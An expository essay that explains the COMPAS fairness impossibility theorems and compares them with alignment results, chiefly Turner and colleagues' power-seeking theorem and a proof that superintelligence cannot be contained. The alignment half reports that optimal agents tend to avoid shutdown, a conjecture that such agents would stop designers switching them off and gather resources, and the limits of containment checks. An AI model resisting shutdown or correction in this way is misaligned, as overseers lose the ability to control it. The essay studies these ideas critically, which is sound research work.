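# What the reception of the fairness impossibility theorems suggests about reading alignment theorems

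## The COMPAS dispute and the two fairness theorems

A fairness impossibility theorem is a proof that several plausible tests of fairness cannot all hold at once. The best-known examples date from 2016 and 2017 and concern risk scores, which estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as commit another crime. Common tests of whether a score treats two groups alike conflict whenever the groups differ in how often the predicted outcome happens. Some readers took this as proof that no design can be fair, and others as a reason to drop one of the tests. Later mathematical work found that much of the conflict goes away if the tests only have to hold approximately, and philosophers and social critics objected that the formulas left out most of what fairness means.

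Research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, also has theorems. Researchers prove them about idealised agents, and others cite them for what they imply about real systems. The most prominent is a 2021 result on whether idealised agents tend to seek power. Its reception has been partly similar to that of the fairness theorems, and the older fairness case gives some idea of how far people can rely on a proof of this kind. Few writers have compared the two cases directly.

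The fairness theorems grew out of a dispute about COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by the American company Northpointe. COMPAS computes scores from 1 to 10 using the answers to 137 questions, which come from the defendant or from criminal records. Race is not one of the questions. In 2008 the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, began scoring nearly everyone it booked into jail and giving the scores to the judges who decide on pretrial release. The office hoped to reduce crowding in the jail without building another.

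In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation of these scores. *Machine Bias* compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 with whether they committed new crimes over the next two years. Among defendants who committed no new crime, Black defendants had received a higher-risk label at almost twice the rate of white defendants. White defendants more often received a low-risk label and then committed a new crime.

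ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains two choices of method that matter for what came after. The reporters counted people as reoffending if they had a new arrest within two years. "Reoffend" has the same meaning here, although arrests are a poor measure of offending. The reporters also counted every score from 5 to 10 as higher risk, merging Northpointe's "medium" and "high" bands, because the company's guide said that supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low scores.

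Northpointe replied that July with a 37-page paper. Its main defence was that the label was equally predictive for both races, since about 60 per cent of the people marked as higher risk reoffended, whether they were Black or white. It called the difference in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently. It also said that the error rates ProPublica had reported were of no practical use to people who work in criminal justice. This objection has some merit, because a judge knows the score but not yet the outcome, so an error rate calculated among people whose outcomes are known cannot guide the decision. ProPublica stood by its findings and answered that things look very different to a defendant, especially one wrongly classed as a future criminal.

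### The counts behind both claims

Both sides were working from the same table.

| | Low risk, did not reoffend (TN) | Higher risk, did not reoffend (FP) | Low risk, reoffended (FN) | Higher risk, reoffended (TP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 990 | 805 | 532 | 1,369 |
| White defendants | 1,139 | 349 | 461 | 505 |

The letters stand for true and false negatives and positives, where a "positive" is a higher-risk label. Every measure in the dispute is a ratio computed from these eight numbers.

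The *base rate* of a group, or its prevalence, is the share of its members who have the outcome being predicted. The base rate of reoffending was 51 per cent for Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39 per cent for white defendants (966 of 2,454).

The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome who get the higher-risk label. ProPublica found an FPR of 45 per cent for Black defendants (805 out of 1,795) and 23 per cent for white defendants (349 out of 1,488). The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome who get the low-risk label. ProPublica found an FNR of 28 per cent for Black defendants and 48 per cent for white defendants. The COMPAS label therefore lacked *error rate balance*, which requires both rates to be equal across groups.

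Northpointe's figure was the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of people with the higher-risk label who have the outcome. It was 63 per cent for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59 per cent for white defendants (505 of 854). A label has *predictive parity* if its PPV is equal across groups, and COMPAS came close.

The FPR and the PPV are easy to confuse because the same 805 people enter both calculations, but the FPR divides them by everyone who did not reoffend, while the PPV calculation divides them by everyone labelled higher-risk. ProPublica itself confused the two in its reply to the company, where it described the 45 per cent as the share of *higher-risk* Black defendants who were misclassified. That share is 37 per cent, against 41 per cent for white defendants, so on this denominator the error rate is slightly higher for white defendants.

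*Calibration* applies to the whole scale rather than to a single cutoff. A risk score is calibrated if, in each group, z per cent of people with a score of z per cent have the outcome. COMPAS scores are not percentages, so analysts checked a looser version, whether people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and found that they roughly do. In *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) reported that among defendants with a score of 7, 60 per cent of white defendants and 61 per cent of Black defendants reoffended. The rates were about as close at the other nine scores.

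The counts contain an error that went unnoticed for three years while researchers used them as a standard test set. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had removed non-reoffenders it could not follow for two full years, but had kept 998 reoffenders whose scores were also too recent. This raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent, so the base rates of 51 and 39 per cent are almost certainly too high, as are the PPVs. The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rates barely change, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. The mathematics that follows requires the base rates to differ but does not depend on their exact values.

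### Chouldechova's identity

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how the two sides' figures are connected in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). One formula relates the base rate, the PPV and the two error rates.

It takes a few lines to derive from the table. Consider any group of N people with base rate p. The number who reoffend is pN. The label catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so

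TP = (1 − FNR) × pN.

Of all the people with the higher-risk label, a share PPV are true positives and a share 1 − PPV are false ones. The false positives therefore number

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

The people who do not reoffend number (1 − p)N, and the false positive rate is FP divided by that total. Putting the pieces together, N cancels and this remains:

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

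For the Black defendants in the table, the three factors are 1,901/1,795, 805/1,369 and 1,369/1,901. Multiplied together, they reduce to 805/1,795, the familiar 45 per cent. The formula is an arithmetic identity, so it holds for any table of this shape, whoever or whatever did the labelling. It constrains whoever designs the score because they have some control over the second and third factors but none over the first, the odds of reoffending in the group.

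Suppose a label had a PPV of 60 per cent and an FNR of 35 per cent in both groups, with Broward County's base rates. Among 2,000 people from the group with a base rate of 51 per cent, 1,020 reoffend, and 663 of them get the higher-risk label. Since 60 per cent of the higher-risk labels are right, another 442 are wrong, and those fall on the 980 people who do not reoffend. The FPR is therefore 45 per cent. Among 2,000 people from the group with a base rate of 39 per cent, 780 reoffend and 507 of them get the label. Another 338 labels fall on the 1,220 who do not reoffend, so the FPR is 28 per cent. This gap of 17 points would appear even if nobody had used race or meant any harm.

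A designer can move the gap elsewhere. Lowering the first group's FPR to 28 per cent while keeping the PPV at 60 per cent raises its FNR from 35 to 60 per cent. On the real data, Chouldechova estimated that the same change would raise the FNR for Black defendants to around 70 per cent. Alternatively, the designer can hold the FPR at 28 per cent and the FNR at 35 per cent in both groups and let the PPV differ. A higher-risk label then means a 71 per cent chance of reoffending in the first group and 60 per cent in the second, so a judge who knows this has a reason to read the same label differently by race. Chouldechova thought equal error rates might be the best choice in some cases, and she plotted a region of near-equal solutions around that point.

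The identity also weakens part of ProPublica's case. Northpointe had accused the reporters of neglecting base rates. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* with likelihood ratios, which it presented as evidence independent of base rates. Each ratio is the share of reoffenders labelled higher-risk divided by the share of non-reoffenders labelled higher-risk, and it was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white ones. But Chouldechova's formula can be rearranged to show that the likelihood ratio equals the odds PPV/(1 − PPV) divided by the odds p/(1 − p). Two groups with the same PPV and different base rates must therefore have different likelihood ratios, so the gap between the ratios restates the original disparity. ProPublica also took the ratios to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but in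 its own table 59 per cent of higher-scored white defendants reoffended, against 63 per cent of higher-scored Black defendants.

Its other piece of evidence is harder to judge. In a regression that held criminal history, age, gender and later reoffending constant, Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score. That could be a sign of bias, but it could also come from a calibrated score that uses other facts, such as whether a defendant has a job, if those facts vary with race and help to predict arrest.

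None of this makes the false positive rate unimportant, and the second half of Chouldechova's paper explains why. Imagine a rule under which everyone with the higher-risk label gets the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average penalties of the two groups then differ by

(maximum − minimum) × (FPR of one group − FPR of the other).

If the minimum sentence is zero, the maximum is twelve months and the error rates are those in the example above, people who do not reoffend serve about two months more, on average, if they belong to the group with the higher base rate. Chouldechova calls this kind of unintended harm, which falls more heavily on one group, disparate impact. She found that the gap in false positive rates persisted among defendants with few or no prior offences and among those charged only with a misdemeanour, so long criminal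 records do not fully explain it.

### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's result is about a yes-or-no label. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result about the scores themselves at about the same time, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

In their model, a *feature vector*, written σ, contains everything the decision-maker knows about a person, so people with the same σ are indistinguishable. A fraction p_σ of them will have the outcome, and the model treats this fraction as known. In practice the designer has to estimate it, but assuming it is known strengthens the impossibility result, because anything impossible with perfect knowledge of the risks is also impossible with less. The two groups differ in how common each feature vector is. A *risk assignment* sorts people into *bins* according to their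 feature vectors, possibly with some randomness, and gives each bin a *score*, which serves as the probability of the outcome for everyone in it. The sorting rule uses only σ and not the group, but this loses no generality, because σ may itself reveal the group.

Kleinberg and colleagues set three conditions:

- (A) *Calibration within groups.* In every bin, and for each group separately, the fraction of people who have the outcome equals the bin's score.
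- (B) *Balance for the negative class.* People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- (C) *Balance for the positive class.* People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

On their reading, Northpointe's defenders had established (A) and ProPublica had shown failures of (B) and (C).

Theorem 1.1 of the paper states that a risk assignment can meet all three conditions only if either the data allow perfect prediction, with every p_σ equal to 0 or 1, or the two groups have equal base rates. With perfect prediction, everyone gets a score of 0 or 1 and there are no errors to distribute. With equal base rates, a designer can put everyone in a single bin and give them all the base rate as their score. This meets all three conditions but gives a judge no information about any individual.

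The proof needs little more than school algebra. By condition (A), the scores in each bin add up to the number of people there who have the outcome. Summed over all bins, this means that a group's average score equals its base rate p. Now let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. By (B) and (C), x and y are the same in both groups. So for each group

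(1 − p)x + py = p.

This is the equation of a straight line in x and y, with one line for each group. With Broward County's base rates, the lines are 0.49x + 0.51y = 0.51 and 0.61x + 0.39y = 0.39. If the base rates were equal, the lines would coincide and any point on them would satisfy all the conditions. Because the base rates differ, the lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Without perfect prediction, at least one condition must fail. For example, if the scores are calibrated and people who reoffend have an average score of 0.6 in both groups, then those who do not reoffend must average 0.42 in the first group and 0.26 in the second.

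Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, reach the same conclusion in one step. Subtract one group's equation from the other's, and what remains is

p₁ − p₂ = (p₁ − p₂)(y − x).

If the base rates differ, y − x must be 1. They also add a third condition, that the scores have the same overall distribution in both groups. They show that when base rates differ, no useful score short of a perfect one can meet any two of calibration, equal error rates and this third condition. This kind of conflict was known before 2016. Matsui Smola and Smola trace it to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and found that they could not all hold at once.

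An obvious reply to Theorem 1.1 is that nobody needs exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues meet it with Theorem 1.2. Suppose each condition holds only to within a relative error ε. Then the data must come close to one of the two exceptions: either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in each group. The function f shrinks to zero as ε does. Their proof supplies an explicit one,

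f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4),

and it is worth putting numbers into it. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, f is about 0.105. Broward County's base rates lie 0.12 apart, so the first exception is out of reach, and people who reoffend would need an average score of almost 0.9. No tool like COMPAS comes near that. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, however, f is about 0.32. A gap of 0.12 then already counts as approximately equal, and the theorem rules out nothing. A sharper proof might yield a smaller f. As it stands, Theorem 1.2 is a strong statement about very small tolerances and has little to say about the looser ones that a court or a company might accept.

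The two results nearly coincide when there are only two bins. The average score of people without the outcome then depends only on the share of them in the upper bin, so balance for the negative class amounts to equal false positive rates. Likewise, balance for the positive class amounts to equal false negative rates. Calibration is still stricter than predictive parity, because it requires both the low-risk and the higher-risk label to mean the same thing across groups, while predictive parity requires this only of the higher-risk label.

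The two theorems differ in their exceptions. Suppose a high-risk label marks only people who are certain to reoffend and misses half of the reoffenders in each group. Its PPV is 100 per cent, its FPR zero and its FNR 50 per cent in both groups, so it has predictive parity and error rate balance even though prediction is far from perfect and the base rates differ. It still fails the test of Kleinberg and colleagues because, with base rates of 51 and 39 per cent, a low-risk label would mean a 34 per cent chance of reoffending in one group and 24 per cent in the other.

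The results differ more when the score has more than two bins. Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given cut-off, because the people above the cut-off may score mostly near the top of the scale in one group and just above the cut-off in the other.

### What the authors did not claim

Kleinberg and colleagues wrote that they did not intend to recommend how to settle conflicts between definitions of fairness, or to determine which definitions a particular tool violates. They do seem to favor calibration, since they say it is "clearly crucial" for a risk tool to satisfy it and that it "may still be important" to know that the tool fails the other two conditions. But the theorem treats all three conditions alike. They conclude that, outside the two exceptions, any assignment of risk scores is open in principle to "natural criticisms on the grounds of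 bias". Some criticism of this kind will therefore always be available to a critic of COMPAS, but the proof does not show whether a given criticism is a good one.

They were also clear that the result is not specific to computers. It applies equally to human decision-makers, since a judge who estimates risks by instinct is also assigning people to bins. Kleinberg's slides on the Collège de France website describe it as a basic limit on assigning estimates to equalise averages, not a theorem about computational power or power of inference. A faster computer therefore doesn't help, and better data help only to the extent that they bring predictions closer to perfect.

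The paper closes with an example from medicine. Suppose more women than men carry some disease. Any test that estimates a person's chance of being a carrier will then either be systematically off for at least one sex, give healthy people of one sex a higher average risk than healthy people of the other, or give carriers of one sex a higher average risk than carriers of the other. Hardly anyone would call such a test sexist for that reason alone. The example usefully separates the arithmetic from the history of race and policing that makes the COMPAS case so charged, but it also leaves out anything in that history that might make one kind of error worse than another.

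Chouldechova's main caveat, near the start of her paper, is that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A tool that passes a given statistical test may still harm some groups more than others, depending on how and where people use it. Her calculation of penalties assumes that a higher-risk label brings a harsher sentence. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets extra support, and there a false positive may benefit the person. With identical error rates, people could therefore object to false positives in sentencing and to false negatives in decisions about support.

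She also did not think her result counted against risk scores as such. She cited a large literature in which statistical tools tend to predict more accurately than professionals, along with work on whether human decisions are racially biased, and she warned against giving up the data-driven approach "on the basis of negative headlines". Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who independently reached a similar impossibility result, also wanted to keep statistical risk assessment. They thought the disparity ProPublica had found was a reason to reconsider the policy around the score. For example, courts could replace money bail with electronic monitoring, so that a false positive would no longer put anyone in jail. But they also told readers of the Washington Post that there is "a mathematical limit to how fair any algorithm" or human decision-maker can be. This version spread most widely, and a headline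 soon shortened it to the claim that bias is mathematically inevitable.

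## The power-seeking theorem in AI alignment

The power-seeking theorem of 2021 is the most useful alignment theorem to compare with the fairness theorems because it began in a similar way. In both cases, people argued in public with words and examples before anyone proved anything, and the theorem addressed a question that the argument had left vague.

The argument was about whether a capable AI would try to gain power whatever goal its makers gave it. Steve Omohundro suggested in 2008 that it would, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012. In Bostrom's account, some intermediate goals are *convergent*, meaning that they help with a wide range of final goals. Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that staying alive is the most obvious candidate, since a dead agent can't fetch coffee or make paperclips. Other candidates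 include gaining resources and information, and most of the candidates are forms of power. Sceptics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, replied that this worry projects human instincts onto machines.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalized part of this dispute. They proved that in a standard model of decision-making, most ways of assigning rewards make it best for an agent to keep its options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had already published a formal model of the worry. Thorstad (2024) explains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the agent in their model moves resources between regions of the universe and is willing to drain any region it is indifferent to. Their model includes assumptions about resources, whereas Turner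 and colleagues make none. Thorstad (2026) writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that most later power-seeking theorems build on the 2021 model.

### States, rewards and power

The model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the usual setting for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. It has a finite number of states and actions, and each state is a complete description of the situation. Alexander Turner, the paper's lead author, gives the example of the video game Pac-Man in his blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, where the state is whatever the screen shows. A fixed rule determines the odds of each possible next state using only the current state and the chosen action.

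A *reward function*, R, gives each state a number. The agent collects the number of every state it passes through, and a *discount rate* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its full value. Later rewards count for more as γ gets closer to 1. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an *optimal policy* maximizes the total. V*(s, γ) is the total that an optimal policy collects starting from state s.

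All of this is textbook material. The new part is the definition of power. Turner and colleagues start from the view, common among philosophers, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Under a single reward function, V* measures how well an agent can achieve one goal from a given state. The average of V* over many reward functions therefore measures how well it can do from there in general. They make two adjustments. They subtract the reward of the starting state, since the agent has no control over where it already is, and they rescale the total, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

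**POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]**

The rescaling turns a total into a reward per step. An agent stuck forever in a state with reward r collects r/(1 − γ) in total, and the formula turns this back into r. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, such a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average reward. A state from which the agent can move to any of three dead ends has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three random draws.

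An action "seeks power" compared with another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much power. This definition involves no motive, so an agent that never computes its own power still seeks it in this sense if its best route passes through states with many options.

### What "most" means

The average depends on which reward functions it includes. If they all reward only shutdown, shutdown is the most powerful state. The early version of the theory, which Turner's blog post explains, avoided this by drawing each state's reward independently from the same distribution. Turner admitted that realistic tasks do not have rewards like this. The published version replaces the random draw with a count.

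A reward function's *orbit* is the set of all reward functions that can be produced by shuffling its values among states. A comparison between two actions holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first action as favour the second. The paper states this for probability distributions over reward functions, of which a single reward function is the simplest case. Turner and colleagues compare the count to a vote in which each member of the orbit has one ballot. Members for which the two actions are equally good in effect abstain. Because a tie is enough, "most" here is weaker than in everyday English.

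The theorem gives a condition under which at least as many reward functions in each orbit favor one action as favor another. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and swapping certain pairs of states turns every future on the left into one on the right. If a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards along with the states makes right strictly better, because whatever made left attractive now lies on the right. Swapping again restores the original function, so two different functions that favor left cannot become the same function that favors right. Each function that favors left therefore has its own counterpart that favors right. If the right also offers worthwhile futures beyond those matching the left's, then in some orbits more functions favor right than left.

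This pairing is the core of the proof, and the paper uses it in two forms. The first holds at every discount rate but requires the copied futures to match step by step, and few environments meet that requirement. The second applies to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, the limiting case γ = 1. The steps along the way don't affect that average, so only the places where the agent can end up have to match. The claims about shutdown depend on the second form.

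### Four end states

A small case shows how the second form works. An agent can shut down, which is a single end state, or move to a hub. From the hub, it must go to one of three other end states, A, B or C. It never leaves an end state once it gets there. The agent is patient, so only the reward of its final state matters. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 different orders.

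Shutdown is the best choice only in the six of the 24 orders that give it the 4. In the other 18, the best end state lies beyond the hub, so staying on is better. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and A turns each of the six orders that favour shutdown into one in which A is best. Swaps with B and with C produce the remaining twelve. The theorem needs only one such swap, from which it concludes only that at least as many orders favour staying on as favour shutdown. The three-to-one margin here comes from having three swaps. Turner and colleagues leave open whether more swaps guarantee a stronger tendency in general.

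A state's power is the best reward the agent can reach from it, averaged over the same orders. For shutdown, this is 2.5. From the hub, the agent can choose the best of three end states, which is worth 4 in 18 orders and 3 in the other six, or 3.75 on average, so moving to the hub counts as seeking power. But one step later the agent enters A, B or C, and its power falls back to 2.5. Turner's blog post compares this to money, which people gain in order to spend. The result is about not closing off options too early, and an agent can behave as it describes without hoarding anything.

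The count also doesn't depend on anything particular to shutdown. Compared with A alone, shutdown has the higher reward in 12 of the 24 orders. It is best in fewer orders than the other three end states combined because it is one state against three, and for the same reason the agent ends up somewhere other than A in 18 orders. Shutdown does differ in that the agent cannot leave it once it has entered. A robot crossing a room may well pass through the middle, even if few reward functions make it best to stay there for good. The agent cannot pass through shutdown, so if it is better off elsewhere, it has to avoid shutdown altogether.

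The tendency to stay on also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares the reward of shutdown with the reward of the hub itself. If the hub's reward is shuffled with the others, each of the two is higher in half of the orders, and the tendency disappears.

When more end states lie beyond the hub, shutdown is best for a smaller share of orders. With 99 of them, it would be best for one order in a hundred. Pac-Man has thousands of possible final situations, and an agent that lets a ghost catch it immediately gets only one of them. For most reward functions, including those unrelated to the game's score, a patient agent does better by staying alive. The effect is smaller in tic-tac-toe. Turner describes a position in which one move keeps five outcomes open and five other moves each end the game at once. The move that prolongs the game is best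 for half of all goals, and each of the others is best for a tenth. Prolonging the game is therefore best for more goals than any other single move, but ending it immediately is still best for half of them.

The Pac-Man result also depends on how the modeller describes the end of the game. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, host Daniel Filan asked Turner what happens if every lost game leads to the same "game over" screen. Turner replied that agents maximising average reward would then not necessarily tend to stay alive. If the screen also shows the final position, there are thousands of end states and the tendency returns. Few people would expect a capable agent's behaviour to depend on such a detail, and Turner agreed that perfectly patient agents are a poor model in this case.

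Under the theorem, agents do not always go where they have most power. Suppose college leads to two careers and trade school leads to a third, and people can also go to college after trade school. Trade school gives more power because it keeps all three careers open, but going straight to college is the more direct route to two of them. Turner used this example in another post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, after Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy had noticed that an earlier interpretation of the mathematics was wrong. An appendix to the 2021 paper works out an environment of the same shape, in which the option with more power (3/4 against 2/3) is the best first step for only a third of reward functions. This problem does not arise for the hub, because shutdown and the hub lead to entirely separate end states.

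### The assumptions

The theorem rests on these conditions:

- The world has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the whole of the current one.
- The agent's goal is a discounted sum or a long-run average of rewards, and each reward depends only on the current state.
- The agent follows an exactly optimal policy.
- There is only one agent. Any other person or machine is part of the fixed rule that determines the next state.
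- The larger set of futures contains an exact relabelled copy of the smaller one.
- Every way of shuffling the rewards counts equally.
- For the result about shutdown, the agent maximises average reward over unlimited time, and shutdown is one end state among several.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks are often only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to generalise. To illustrate the problem with assuming optimality, they note that some policy would pick the winning lottery ticket, yet nobody would say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, later extended the approach to agents that are not optimal. The requirement of an exact copy is also delicate. Turner told Filan he suspected that changing one transition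 probability by 0.0001 should weaken the conclusion only slightly, but he had not yet proved it.

The condition on goals matters most when the theorem is used to support Bostrom's claim. Tarsney argues that because this claim covers a wide range of goals and situations, a result that assumes a particular kind of goal and environment can give it only limited support. Tarsney's own formal version allows any ranking of final outcomes, and Tarsney names the 2021 paper as its closest precedent. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but also finds that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about the agent's goals, which makes the claim less useful for prediction.

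The equal count is a different kind of assumption, because it defines "most" and does not describe how people choose reward functions. According to a footnote in the 2021 paper, people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others, and according to its discussion, designers usually try to specify a good one. Six orders in 24 therefore does not mean that a real system has a 25 per cent chance of accepting shutdown, and applying the count to trained systems would require a separate argument.

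### What the paper proves and what it conjectures

Turner and colleagues prove that when one set of end states contains a relabelled copy of another, at least as many reward assignments make it optimal to end up in the first set as in the second. Where shutdown is a single end state and the agent can reach others, optimal policies therefore tend to avoid shutdown. This is a substantial answer to the charge of anthropomorphism, because the tendency comes from the layout of the environment and nothing in the model resembles a human instinct.

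In the discussion section, Turner and colleagues imagine a real agent that misbehaves and designers who try to switch it off. They suggest that an agent maximising average reward would generally stop the designers if it could. They then conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". None of the theorems establishes this. The model has no separate quantity for resources and no second agent with its own goals, so it cannot represent harm to other agents. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking policies disempower others, and they caution that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power.

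Thorstad finds the step from avoiding shutdown to gathering resources "somewhat terse" and tries to supply the missing argument. An agent might take resources to gain more options and to prevent people from using those resources to limit its options. But Thorstad, following the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, notes that disempowering people could also reduce the agent's options, since it might leave fewer others to interact with. And even an agent that values its options may not value them enough to cause a catastrophe for their sake.

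Much also depends on whether one agent's gain is another's loss. In the AXRP interview, Turner described preliminary work with Jacob Stavrianos on games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same constant. The players' combined power is at least that constant, and equals it only when everyone is playing the best reply to everyone else. Two bad chess players can each have the power to win, because each could beat the other by playing perfectly. As both improve, their combined power falls toward the constant. This fits the conjecture where interests are directly opposed. Turner had no formal result for other situations, but he expected that an AI would have to take much of its power from people, because people already compete for it.

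The paper's title uses "optimal", "tend" and "power" in technical senses, and a reader who takes them in the ordinary way can easily mistake the theorem for the conjecture. Turner distinguished the two more carefully in the interview, saying that the paper by itself should not significantly change anyone's view of the risk from real AI. He later came to doubt that it was relevant to alignment at all.

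## The view that the theorems set limits no design can escape

Many readers think the theorems set limits that no design can escape. This is partly right for the fairness theorems, which hold for any method of scoring, human or machine. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no score can pass every test, so engineers have reason to stop looking for one and to disclose which test they have chosen to fail.

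Jon Kleinberg told ProPublica that when he first heard about the COMPAS dispute, he hoped to find a score that would reduce the false findings and keep the positive predictive value intact: "We thought, can we fix it?" He and his co-authors downloaded the data and realised that they could not, and because they proved it, others do not need to keep looking for such a score.

Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, draw the practical conclusion that "you can't have it all". They count at least six kinds of fairness and write that, except in trivial cases, no tool can satisfy all of them at once or maximize both fairness and accuracy.

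In an example from Berk and colleagues, a difference in how often two groups fail on parole is enough to make equal error rates conflict with equally reliable predictions. Of 1,000 women on parole, 500 fail. A tool predicts failure for 300 of those 500, and also for 200 of the 500 who succeed. The false positive and false negative rates are therefore both 40 per cent, and 40 per cent of the predictions of each kind are wrong. For the men, Berk and colleagues double the number who fail but keep the number who succeed and both error rates the same. Now 25 per cent of the predictions of failure are wrong, and 57 per cent of the predictions of success. Retuning the tool so that predictions of success are wrong 40 per cent of the time for men too lowers the men's false negative rate to 20 per cent, while the women's stays at 40.

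If no tool can pass every fairness test, a single test result cannot prove a vendor's claim that its tool is fair or a critic's claim that it is badly designed. Somebody has to decide whose errors matter more and defend that decision publicly. Berk and colleagues leave this to others. They do not try to translate their definitions into philosophical or legal terms, partly because they feel they lack the expertise. They also note that some trade-offs are inevitable and others only common, a distinction that popular accounts often omit.

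### The headline of December 2016

In December 2016 ProPublica reported on the new theorems under a headline that called bias in criminal risk scores "mathematically inevitable". But the article's opening sentence traced the bias more narrowly to "the test's design", which aims at predictive parity. A few paragraphs later, ProPublica added that developers might be able to revise the formulas so that they wronged fewer Black defendants and predicted crime just as accurately.

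The evidence for this came from Chouldechova, who had reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. ProPublica reported that the revised formula was still 59 per cent correct for white defendants, while its "predictive accuracy" for Black defendants rose from 63 to 69 per cent. These figures do not show an overall improvement, because they are positive predictive values, which cover only the people labelled higher risk.

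The Broward County counts give an idea of the trade-off. If the Black defendants in the table had the white defendants' error rates, 23 and 48 per cent, the number of people wrongly labelled higher-risk would fall from 805 to 421, but the number of reoffenders labelled low-risk would rise from 532 to 907. The PPV would be about 70 per cent, close to the reported 69, and the share of all labels that are correct would stay at about 64 per cent. ProPublica was therefore right that the score could predict about as well as before.

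Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the theorem does not determine. The adjustment also requires a different cut-off for each race, which many people would resist. As Chouldechova told ProPublica, "You would have to treat people differently."

The headline follows from the theorems only if failing any one of the tests counts as bias. By that definition bias is inevitable, but Kleinberg's medical test for carriers of a disease is also biased, and calling something biased no longer means that anything is wrong with it. In *Machine Bias*, ProPublica had used the word more narrowly, to mean unequal error rates. Bias in that sense is not inevitable, because Chouldechova had just removed it. Officials in Broward County told ProPublica that they had changed nothing in response to the investigation or the research papers. They may have had other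 reasons, but officials who believe a bias is inevitable have little reason to try to correct it.

### The containment theorem

The closest counterpart in alignment is a theorem about containing a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether running that program on that input would harm humans. The proof starts from Alan Turing's result in the 1930s that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

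The argument is by contradiction. Suppose someone has written a perfect harm checker. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if that run ends, does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T stops on I, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program stops on any input. Turing proved that no program can do this, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

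This result is about programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program, so a guarantee about the machine would require a guarantee about every program.

Even a superintelligent overseer could not solve the halting problem in general. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that intelligent machines are physical devices, and that contemporary physics gives no reason to think a physical device can compute anything an ordinary computer could not compute with enough time and memory. But Fox disputes the claim by Alfonseca and colleagues that people might be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. They based it on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result about halting to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Fox argues that the theorem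 does not in general settle whether a machine is intelligent, contained or moral, so deciding such questions is not necessarily impossible.

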